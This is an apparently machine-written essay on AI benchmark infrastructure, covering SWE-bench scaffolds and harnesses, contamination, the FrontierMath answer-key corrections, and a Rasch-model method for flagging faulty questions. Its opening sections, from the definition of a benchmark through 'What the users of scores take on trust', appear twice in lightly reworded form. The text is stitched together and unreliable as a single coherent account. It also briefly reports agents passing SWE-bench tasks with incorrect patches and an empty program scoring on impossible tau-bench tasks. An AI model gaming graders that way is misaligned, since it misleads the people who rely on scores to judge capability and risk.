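# Making AI evaluation and benchmark infrastructure visible to the developers who depend on it

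## What produces a test score, and why its users rarely see it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, traces the word to land surveying, where a groove cut in a fixed surface held a level support, or bench, for the surveyor's measuring rod. Because the groove stayed in place, surveyors could compare heights. Comparing AI models also requires a fixed reference, which is harder to get. A model's score, usually a single percentage, depends on the model, but also on the tasks and their answer keys, the graders (the test suites, matching rules, judge models or people that decide whether an attempt succeeded), the software that runs the test, the machines it runs on and the arithmetic that produces the final figure. Together these make up the evaluation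 stack, which few people who use scores ever see.

Coding benchmarks are a convenient place to look at the stack because nearly every layer is software that somebody chose and configured. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists successors that cover other programming languages, add visual material or set longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released with the original team in August 2024, is unusually well documented. It is also in decline. Audits have found faults in its tests, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation's page on its own runs, now carries the label "Flawed".

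### One bug report on its way to a percentage

One SWE-bench task is to fix a small bug in sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user found that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because it tried to use a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses this as an example of a good task.

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that touched the project's test files. They then ran those tests before and after each change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing. Each remaining task consists of a bug report, the code before the repair, the human repair and some tests. Those tests are used to grade AI models,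 although the programmers wrote them to maintain their own library. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and dropped any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. A reader can learn nearly all of this because the benchmark's makers published their method and OpenAI published the developers' annotations.

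An evaluator runs the task in a container, a sealed software environment that holds sympy exactly as it was before the repair. The SWE-bench team builds one per task. The evaluator also adds its own rules. Epoch AI, which documents its rules, cuts off network access and deletes the project's recorded history from after the date of the bug report, since a model could otherwise look up the human repair there. The machine running the container also affects results, but people who read the score seldom learn anything about that machine.

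A scaffold is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. The 2023 experiments had no loop, so the model wrote its repair in one go. The average codebase had 438,000 lines, far more than a model could take in, so a search program picked out files by matching words in the bug report. At one common setting, the search missed every file edited in the human repair in almost half of the tasks, leaving the model little chance of solving them. Claude 2, the best model in the study, resolved 1.96% of tasks with this search and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the right files. Epoch AI's current scaffold gives the model a command line and editing tools, and after each action the model sees the result and its remaining budget before continuing. Epoch AI also uses the prompt to tell the model to leave the tests alone, because even a sensible rewrite would fail the grading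 tests if it renamed a function. The evaluator chooses the scaffold, so when a company evaluates its own model, readers know what scaffold it used only if the company describes it. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

Each turn of the loop is a call to the model, usually over the network to a company that serves it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* separates the benchmark's setup, which the evaluator controls, from access to the model, much of which the evaluator does not control. The evaluator may limit how much text the model can produce. Epoch AI allows two million tokens (word fragments), not counting text the server has stored from earlier turns, before it makes the model submit what it has. But the serving company may cut a reply short or send back an empty one, as some did when Epoch AI tested several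 of them. A reader of the score cannot tell that this happened, and the evaluator may miss it too.

The model outputs a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. A program called the harness presents tasks, runs the model, calls the grader and records the results. It also applies the patch to the code with a standard tool. Many attempts failed at this step in 2023, when only about 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied. A patch in the wrong format and a patch with the wrong idea both count as failures.

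SWE-bench then runs tests that the model has not seen. One checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for the input that used to crash. Others check that the rest of sympy still works; across SWE-bench, the median task has 51 of these. Every test must pass, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks another function scores zero, the same as no patch. The tests are public, so a patient reader could read them and judge whether the zero was fair.

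The last step divides the number of tasks resolved by the number of tasks counted, and even that second number varies. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because 16 do not work reliably on its machines. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks, and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489. The harm is probably slight. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would move one model's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and that the difference could reach 3.2 points only in an extreme case. Still, someone who saw only the percentages would have no reason to suspect that they referred to different sets of tasks.

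### What the users of scores take on trust

Scores on the same benchmark are often produced in different ways, but the researchers who use them to see which methods work assume otherwise. The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review their own work. In response, the SWE-bench site now shows results for every model in the same small scaffold by default, and it marks the runs that its own team performed or checked.

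People who decide whether a model is safe to release assume that failing a test means the model lacks the ability. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities. It worried that defective tasks in the original benchmark made models look weaker than they were, which could lead a safety team to underestimate their risk. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the screened version. Some of that gain may have come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

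Customers and investors mostly see scores in announcements. Grill, in *Constructing Capabilities*, describes how Google introduced its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023 with a figure of 90% for "general" capability, against 86.4% for ChatGPT. Grill objects that companies choose and present the tests of products they want to sell. Outside evaluators exist, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post in favour of independent auditors, observes that their scores are not the ones people cite most often. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the developers' own scores that Epoch AI checked on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, closely matched the results of its own runs, but I would not generalize far from that.

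## What produces a test score, and why its users rarely see it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, traces the word to land surveying, where a groove in a fixed surface held a level support, or bench, for the surveyor's measuring rod. Because the groove stayed in place, surveyors could compare heights. Comparing AI models also requires a fixed reference, which is harder to maintain. A model's score, usually a single percentage, depends on the model, but also on the tasks and their answer keys, the graders (the test suites, matching rules, judge models or people that decide whether an attempt succeeded), the software that runs the test, the machines it runs on and the calculation of the final result. Together these make up the evaluation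 stack, which few people who use scores ever see.

Coding benchmarks make the stack easy to examine because nearly every layer is software that somebody chose and configured. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects into 2,294 tasks. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists successors that cover other programming languages, add visual material or set longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released with the original team in August 2024, is unusually well documented. It is also in decline. Audits have found faults in its tests, and *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research organisation Epoch AI documents its own runs, now carries the label "Flawed".

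### One bug report on its way to a percentage

One SWE-bench task is to fix a small bug in sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user had found that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code tried to use a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this task as an example of a good one.

To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss their projects. They selected changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that touched the project's test files. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one test go from failing to passing. Each resulting task includes a bug report, the code before the repair, the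 human repair and some tests. The tests are used to grade AI models, though programmers wrote them to maintain their own library. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. A reader can learn nearly all of this because Jimenez and colleagues published their method and OpenAI published the developers' annotations.

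To run the task, an evaluator needs a container, a sealed software environment that holds sympy exactly as it was before the repair. The SWE-bench team builds one container per task, and the evaluator adds its own rules. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's recorded history after the date of the bug report so that a model can't look up the human repair. It documents both rules. The machine running the container can also affect results, but people who read the score seldom learn anything about it.

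A scaffold is the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. The 2023 experiments had no loop. The average codebase had 438,000 lines, far more than a model could take in, so a search program selected files by matching words in the bug report, and the model wrote its repair in a single attempt. In almost half of the tasks, the search, limited to 27,000 tokens (word fragments), found none of the files that the human repair had edited, so the model had little chance of success. Claude 2, the best model in the study, resolved 1.96% of tasks with this search and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the right files.

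Epoch AI's current scaffold lets the model take one action at a time and see the result before continuing, with a reminder of its remaining budget at each step. The model has a command line and editing tools. The prompt includes an instruction to leave the tests alone, because a sensible rewrite that renamed a function would fail the tests that decide the grade. The evaluator chooses all of this. When a company announces its own score, the company is the evaluator, and readers know the scaffold only if the company describes it. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

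Each turn of the loop calls the model, usually over the network to a company that serves it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* separates the setup of a benchmark, which the evaluator decides, from access to the model, much of which the evaluator does not control. For example, the evaluator can cap the total amount of text, but the serving company may cut a reply short or send back an empty one, as some did when Epoch AI compared several of them. A reader of the score cannot discover this, and the evaluator may miss it too.

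The model outputs a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The evaluation harness is the program that presents tasks, runs the model, calls the grader and records the results. It applies the patch to the code with a standard tool that the benchmark's makers chose and named in their paper. In 2023, only about 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied. A patch in the wrong format counts as a failure, just as a patch with the wrong idea does.

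SWE-bench then runs tests that the model has not seen. One checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for the input that used to crash. Others check that the rest of sympy still works; across SWE-bench, the median task has 51 of these. Every test must pass, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks a function elsewhere in sympy scores zero, the same as no patch. The tests are public, so a patient reader could read them and judge whether the zero was fair.

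The last step divides the number of tasks resolved by the number of tasks included, which evaluators set differently. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because 16 do not work reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This probably distorts scores only slightly. Epoch AI calculates that omitting its 16 tasks would change one model's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and that the difference could reach 3.2 points only in an extreme case. Still, someone who saw only the percentages would have no reason to suspect that they were based on different sets of tasks.

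### What the users of scores take on trust

Two scores on the same benchmark are often produced in different ways, but researchers assume otherwise when they use scores to see which methods work. The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. The SWE-bench site therefore has a default view that shows every model run in the same small scaffold, and it marks the runs its own team performed or checked.

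People who decide whether a model is safe to release assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities. It worried that defective tasks in the original benchmark made models look weaker than they were. That error is dangerous in a safety assessment because a model that fails impossible tasks looks less capable and so less risky. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened version, SWE-bench Verified. Some of that gain may have come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

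Customers and investors mostly see scores in announcements. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported 90% for "general" capability, against 86.4% for ChatGPT. Grill, who describes this announcement in *Constructing Capabilities*, objects that companies choose and present the tests of products they want to sell, so buyers have to trust the seller's choice of test. Outside evaluators exist, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post in favour of independent auditors, says their scores are not the ones people cite most often. However, when Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, with its own runs, most matched closely. That may not hold for coding agents, because a GPQA test consists of little more than a question, four answers and a template, so few parts can differ.

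Of the people who use test scores, regulators are the furthest removed from how they are produced. Eriksson and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, note that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help officials judge how accurate and robust high-risk systems are and decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. An official who applies these rules trusts that someone else has checked the test. But after reviewing about 110 studies critical of benchmarks, the researchers report that it is often hard to trace who made a benchmark's dataset, when, and how. They want benchmarks to meet the same transparency demands as the models.

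### Infrastructure, and looking at it on purpose

People commonly depend on things without seeing them, and sociologists have a vocabulary for this. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) studied a shared digital library for some 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny worm. Most of the biologists interviewed liked the system, but most had not signed on. The paper concluded that infrastructure is a relation between a thing and someone's work. A cook treats the water supply as part of making dinner, a plumber treats the same pipes as the job itself, and a city planner treats them as a variable in an equation.

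Star and Ruhleder list eight properties of infrastructure, several of which fit benchmarks closely. Newcomers to a field learn to take its equipment for granted as they become members. New systems build on existing ones and inherit their limits, as SWE-bench inherited the tests that sympy's programmers happened to write. People don't notice working infrastructure until it breaks, for example when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

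That last property, becoming visible on breakdown, fits evaluation infrastructure less well, because a fault can go unnoticed for a long time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 evaluation harnesses in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* and point out that a fault in one can appear as a small shift in the score, with no error message. A broken harness may report 61% where a sound one would report 64%, and 61% looks plausible. Of the harnesses in the study, 22.8% quantified the uncertainty of their scores and 8.8% raised an alert when a score fell between runs.

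People can also examine infrastructure deliberately. Star and Ruhleder call this "infrastructural inversion", a term they take from Geoffrey Bowker (1994). A historian who does this treats changes in the support system as part of the explanation, rather than as background to what people and inventions did. Star and Ruhleder's example is a history of American management in which the file folder is a central factor.

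For someone who uses a benchmark, inversion means treating the apparatus as a possible cause of the score. A score can rise because the model changed or because something around it did. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. The same models performed significantly better. Epoch AI recorded the change, raised its version number to 2.0.0 and removed the older results from its default graph, so an attentive reader can tell what happened. Checking the apparatus means finding out who ran the test, in which version and on how many tasks, and opening a few run records, the stored logs of what the model saw, wrote and did. This work is fairly dull and nobody can do it for every score, but it seems reasonable to do it for the scores that a decision depends on.

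### Measuring the right thing, and measuring it properly

Inversion reveals two kinds of faults that people often confuse. A test may fail to measure what its users care about, or the apparatus may run a good test badly. Zhao and colleagues call the first a problem of benchmark validity and the second a problem of operational reliability, and treat them as independent.

If the container for the `kernS` task held the wrong version of some other library, the tests would fail whatever the model wrote. The task itself would still be good, and an engineer could repair the container and run it again. Another SWE-bench task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, has a flaw in the test itself. According to the bug report, a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a discussion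 the model never sees. Even when the container works perfectly, this test can reject good repairs every time. Repeating the run gives the same result, so consistent results are poor evidence that a test is sound.

Four terms describe the ways in which a correctly executed test can still mislead.

**Construct validity** is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Google's figure for "general" capability came from MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model might answer them all correctly and still be of little use for work where it has to come up with the answer itself.

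**Task validity** holds when a solver can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, which includes customer service tasks for a simulated airline. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. A program that returned nothing passed those tasks. It scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, even though it contained no ticket rules.

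**Outcome validity** holds when the grader reports success if and only if the solver has completed the task. The scikit-learn test violates this by rejecting correct solutions. Tests can also accept incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect patches. Even the admired `kernS` test checks one expression, so a patch that handled only that expression would pass. OpenAI's developers mainly judged whether tests rejected valid solutions, and could note in an optional comment if a test was easy to pass with an incorrect solution.

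**Contamination** is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. The repair to `kernS` has been on GitHub for years, and a model trained on it could reproduce it from memory. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that large models had probably been trained on SWE-bench tasks. Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing tasks from before and after 2023, and found little difference in performance for most models, with GPT-4 as the exception. But those models solved at most about one task in twenty, which left few successes to compare. Epoch AI cuts network access and deletes the project's later history, which stops a model from looking up the answer during the test but not from reproducing one it learned in training.

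## Checking the tasks: what they stand for and whether their answers are right

When people quote a benchmark score, they usually name an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or medical knowledge, without describing the questions. They assume that success on those questions shows the ability and that the answer key is right.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers connect their tasks to the abilities they claim to measure. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, cut these to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one specialist answered a fixed list of questions about how the makers defined the ability, where the tasks came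 from, how the scoring worked and what evidence supported the claims.

Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only about two papers in five gave a definition that researchers widely accept.

Sampling was weaker. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks that could test the ability, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Convenient data has quirks that can limit what a score predicts. For example, if a benchmark reuses an exam that students sit without calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and the score won't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

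Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it measured.

These percentages are less precise than they look. When two specialists reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure for statistics is probably more reliable than the one for "contested" definitions, because it is easier to check whether a paper has error bars than to judge whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

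### Writing the assumption down

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems, to show how an auditor might proceed. They separate the ability (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (answering word problems) and the scoring rule (an exact match with the answer key). The combined assumption is roughly that a model can reason through mathematics in several steps if its final answers match the key. Writing this assumption down lets an auditor look for ways it might be false.

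A model might also fail a task because it lacks some other skill the task requires. GSM8K also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic, and its makers gave their own model a calculator because they saw that arithmetic could interfere. Bean and colleagues recommend building a calculator into the benchmark, since otherwise scores will differ between evaluators who supply one and those who don't. More generally, they advise testing the side skill separately. If a benchmark demands a strict output format, for example, the auditor can separately measure how well models follow it and let them retry when they get it wrong.

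A model might also succeed without reasoning because of contamination, meaning that the test problems were in its training data. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did markedly worse on them, which suggests that the original problems were contaminated. Rewording the original problems is another check, because a model that can reason should still solve them.

The auditor can then read the failures. The benchmark is measuring roughly the right thing if most of them are failures of reasoning rather than formatting slips.

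Finally, the auditor can compare the benchmark with others. Its scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with its use as a test of general logical reasoning.

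### Faulty questions

An auditor could do all of this and still miss that some of GSM8K's answers are wrong. Researchers have known about such errors for years. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) recount that Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels across ten popular datasets in 2021, and that Gema and colleagues later reviewed the multiple-choice test MMLU and published a re-annotated version, MMLU-Redux. Vendrow and colleagues did the same for GSM8K in 2025 and found that about 5% of its questions were invalid.

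Errors in five percent of the questions can change a ranking a lot. On the uncorrected GSM8K, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom, and after the corrections it ranked second from the top. The likely reason is that GSM8K had become too easy. When most models answer nearly all the sound questions correctly, their ranking depends on the faulty ones.

Many faults come from copying. Some MMLU questions refer to an earlier question in the original exam that wasn't copied with them. Others lost their correct answer when someone cut the options from five to four. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software misread the numeral seven as a three, which eliminated the right answer to a question about counting nouns. Other questions were flawed from the start, such as a medical question that asks for the "second most common" cause of something, which may differ by country and year.

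### The FrontierMath audit

Such faults are harder to find when the questions are difficult. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI developed it with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI, which has access to much of it. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large integer, that a program can check, so nobody has to grade a proof. But if the stored answer is wrong, the program will reject every correct solution.

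Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explained in *FrontierMath* that Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. They considered this comparable to the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images. Epoch AI's later article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, estimated an error rate of 7% for the original release.

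At first, errors turned up one at a time. The January 2026 change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two faulty problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier. One had a defective grader and the other a defective problem statement. Epoch AI also corrected the wording of a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written but were marked wrong under the answer key.

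Then, on 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were correct, but wanted a thorough human review before it published new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June, with the changes that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records:

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
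|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The final share is higher than the one-third that the AI-assisted review had flagged by May. Either that review kept finding errors or the human reviewers found more themselves. Epoch AI did not describe the reviewers' procedure in either notice, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because all but twelve of the problems are private.

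### What the corrections did to scores

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. The ranking probably changed little because models still differed widely on the problems without errors, unlike on GSM8K.

GPT-5.2 scored 17% on the old Tier 4 at a high effort setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 32% on the new one, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Those percentages are consistent with solving 8 of 48 private problems and then 13 of 41. If the model had still solved only eight, the smaller total would have raised its score to just 19.5%, so most of the increase seems to come from problems that Epoch AI corrected. However, the two runs may have used different settings, and this is only one model.

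The errors had also made the benchmark look harder than it was. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a record of 50% on Tiers 1–3. Because 43% of the problems contained errors, a reader would have been wrong to assume that the other half was too difficult for AI. Epoch AI also overlooked some of the errors in its article on what was within reach, where it estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, allowed 10% for errors, and inferred that the remaining 20% was probably too difficult for them. With an error rate of 42%, faulty problems could account for all of the 30% that the models were not expected to solve.

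Comparing scores from different versions is risky for the same reason. OpenAI reported 51.7% for GPT-5.5 on the old Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI reported 87% for Claude Fable 5 on the new ones, a gap of 35 points. When both models were tested on the corrected Tier 4, the gap was about 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The tiers are different, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the corrections, but the 35-point gap is clearly a poor measure of the difference between the models.

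### Why the first estimate was so low

Bad luck in the sample can't explain a first estimate of 5%. If 42% of all problems were faulty, a sample of only 20 would have about a 1 in 3,500 chance of containing one faulty problem or none.

It's hard to believe that the problems Epoch AI added after the first estimate explain the higher error rate found later. An early version from November 2024 already had 180 problems. If 5% of those were faulty, nearly all of the 120 or so that Epoch AI later added to Tiers 1–3 would have to be faulty too. Epoch AI may have applied a stricter standard in 2026, though it described the errors as critical, which suggests that they went beyond wording.

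The most plausible explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. A second review can only count the errors that the reviewer notices:

observed error rate = true error rate × share of errors that reviewers notice

If the true rate was 42% and the observed rate 5%, reviewers noticed about 12% of the faulty problems. That is low but not absurd, because solving a problem from scratch could take days, while reading the author's solution and finding it convincing is much quicker. The first round of review had also removed the errors that mathematicians find easily, so similar reviewers were likely to miss the ones that remained.

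In 2024, AI was little help to reviewers, because no model Epoch AI tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. When a model's answer differed from the key, the model was almost certainly wrong. By 2026, models could solve a large share of the problems, so a disagreement was a reason to check the key. This explanation is inferred from the dates and scores and does not come from Epoch AI. If it is right, a low error rate from a second review of hard problems is weak evidence that the answers are correct, unless the reviewers solved the problems independently.

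### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Truong and colleagues at Stanford developed a way to find suspicious questions without reading them, using only a table of which models answered which questions correctly. If strong models tend to fail a question and weak models tend to pass it, something may be wrong with the question.

The method starts from an assumption that people make whenever they report an average score, which is that the total number of correct answers contains everything the test can reveal about a model's ability. Imagine two models with the same total, and with identical answers except that one solved question j and missed question k, while the other did the reverse. If only the total matters, this difference can't reveal anything about which model is more able. The odds of solving j, divided by the odds of solving k, must therefore be the same at every level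 of ability. From this, and from the assumption that answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed, Truong and colleagues derive a standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

P(model i solves question j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − zⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is a single number representing the ability of model i, and zⱼ is the difficulty of question j. The chance of success rises with ability on every question. So if one ability drives all the answers, models that solve one question should be more likely to solve any other, and no two questions should be negatively correlated. Truong and colleagues use three statistics to look for violations.

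The average tetrachoric correlation compares a question with each of the others in turn. For questions j and k, let a be the share of models that solve both, b the share that solve only j, c the share that solve only k, and d the share that solve neither. The covariance is ad − bc, which is negative when success on one question goes with failure on the other. The tetrachoric correlation ρⱼₖ has the same sign. It treats each pass or fail as a hidden continuous score that falls above or below a cutoff, and estimates the correlation between the two hidden scores. With N questions, the average for question j is

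Tⱼ = Σ ρⱼₖ / (N − 1), summing over every other question k.

The item scalability coefficient adds up the covariances and divides by the variation one would expect by chance:

Zⱼ = √(N − 1) × Σ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) / √(Σ Var(Xⱼ) Var(Xₖ))

Xⱼ is 1 for a model that solves question j and 0 for a model that fails it, and both sums again run over all the other questions. The factor √(N − 1) is the same for all questions, so it doesn't affect which ones look worst.

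The item-total correlation compares the question with the models' total scores, S:

rⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, S) / (σ(Xⱼ) × σ(S))

where σ is the standard deviation. Under the Rasch model this should be positive, because more able models solve more questions overall and are also more likely to solve this one.

The table below shows an invented example with six models and five questions. The answer key for question 5 is wrong and happens to match a common mistake.

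| Invented model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 (wrong key) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Item-total correlation | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.78 | |

One of the six models solves both question 2 and question 5, three solve only question 2, two solve only question 5, and none fails both. The covariance between the two questions is therefore (1/6 × 0) − (3/6 × 2/6), or about −0.17. Question 5 also has a negative covariance with each of the other three questions. Its scalability coefficient is −2.9, while the other questions have coefficients between 0.7 and 1.0. Its item-total correlation is −0.78 because the models that pass it average 2 points and the models that fail it average 3.7. Question 5 stands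 out on all three statistics. The tetrachoric correlations, however, are all at their minimum of −1, which is an artefact of having so few models.

The wrong key also makes models C and D look equal. Correcting it would add a point to A, B and C and subtract one from D, E and F, leaving C with 4 and D with 2.

### How well the method works

Truong and colleagues first tested the method on 997 GSM8K questions, using answers from 90 models. Earlier annotators had marked 88 of these questions as invalid (nearly 9%, more than the 5% that the paper gives for GSM8K elsewhere). The three statistics found invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement between models. They did best near the top of the list, and none found all the invalid questions.

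The researchers then ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by average tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious from each to reviewers, usually specialists. For example, two licensed medical professionals read the medical questions, and a native Thai speaker read the Thai exam. In the benchmark with the highest rate of flaws, 84% of the flagged questions (42 of 50) were flawed, so users should expect a lower rate on a typical benchmark.

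A list of flagged questions is worth producing only if it contains more faulty questions than a random sample of the same size. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, then checked its work and found that about 30% were invalid. Nearly all of those were grading problems, where the program rejected a correct answer because of its format. At that rate, a reviewer who picks 50 questions at random will find about 15 faulty ones. The flagged list for GSM8K did at least include 16 invalid questions that the earlier annotators had missed.

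The method needs many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. Many models share training data and designs, so they resemble one another far more than human test-takers do, and 80 models provide less information than 80 people would.

The assumption of a single ability can also fail. Suppose a small Thai company trains a model that is weak overall but good at questions about Thai customs. It might correctly answer a sound question about customs that stronger models get wrong, and the method would flag that question. Truong and colleagues analyse this case by giving each model several abilities, which each question draws on in different proportions. Correlations between questions stay positive as long as models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, and greater ability never makes a correct answer less likely.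 Otherwise, a sound question can correlate negatively with other questions. A flag should therefore lead to human review, not automatic deletion.

The opposite failure, a bad question that looks normal, is harder to guard against. If the strongest models have memorised a wrong answer key, the faulty question will look normal because they will pass it. If every model fails a question, its scores have zero variance and the correlations are undefined. Models solved almost none of FrontierMath in 2024, so the method could not have found most of the errors that Epoch AI corrected in 2026.

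## Checking the graders: test suites and judge models

A grader can reject correct work, which lowers a score, or accept incorrect work, which raises it. The two mistakes don't simply cancel out, because their effect depends on how good the model is. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct attempts and accepts 5% of incorrect ones:

reported score = true success rate × 0.90 + true failure rate × 0.05

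A model that solves 80% of the tasks will score 73%, and one that solves 10% will score 13.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 59.5. A perfect model would score 90%, and someone who saw scores level off there might conclude that AI had stopped improving.

This calculation assumes that the grader treats all models alike. Some graders don't, and then even the ranking can be wrong.

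### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned task validity and outcome validity into a list of practical checks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on their own experience, faults other researchers had reported, and 17 benchmarks that major AI companies use or that won awards at academic conferences.

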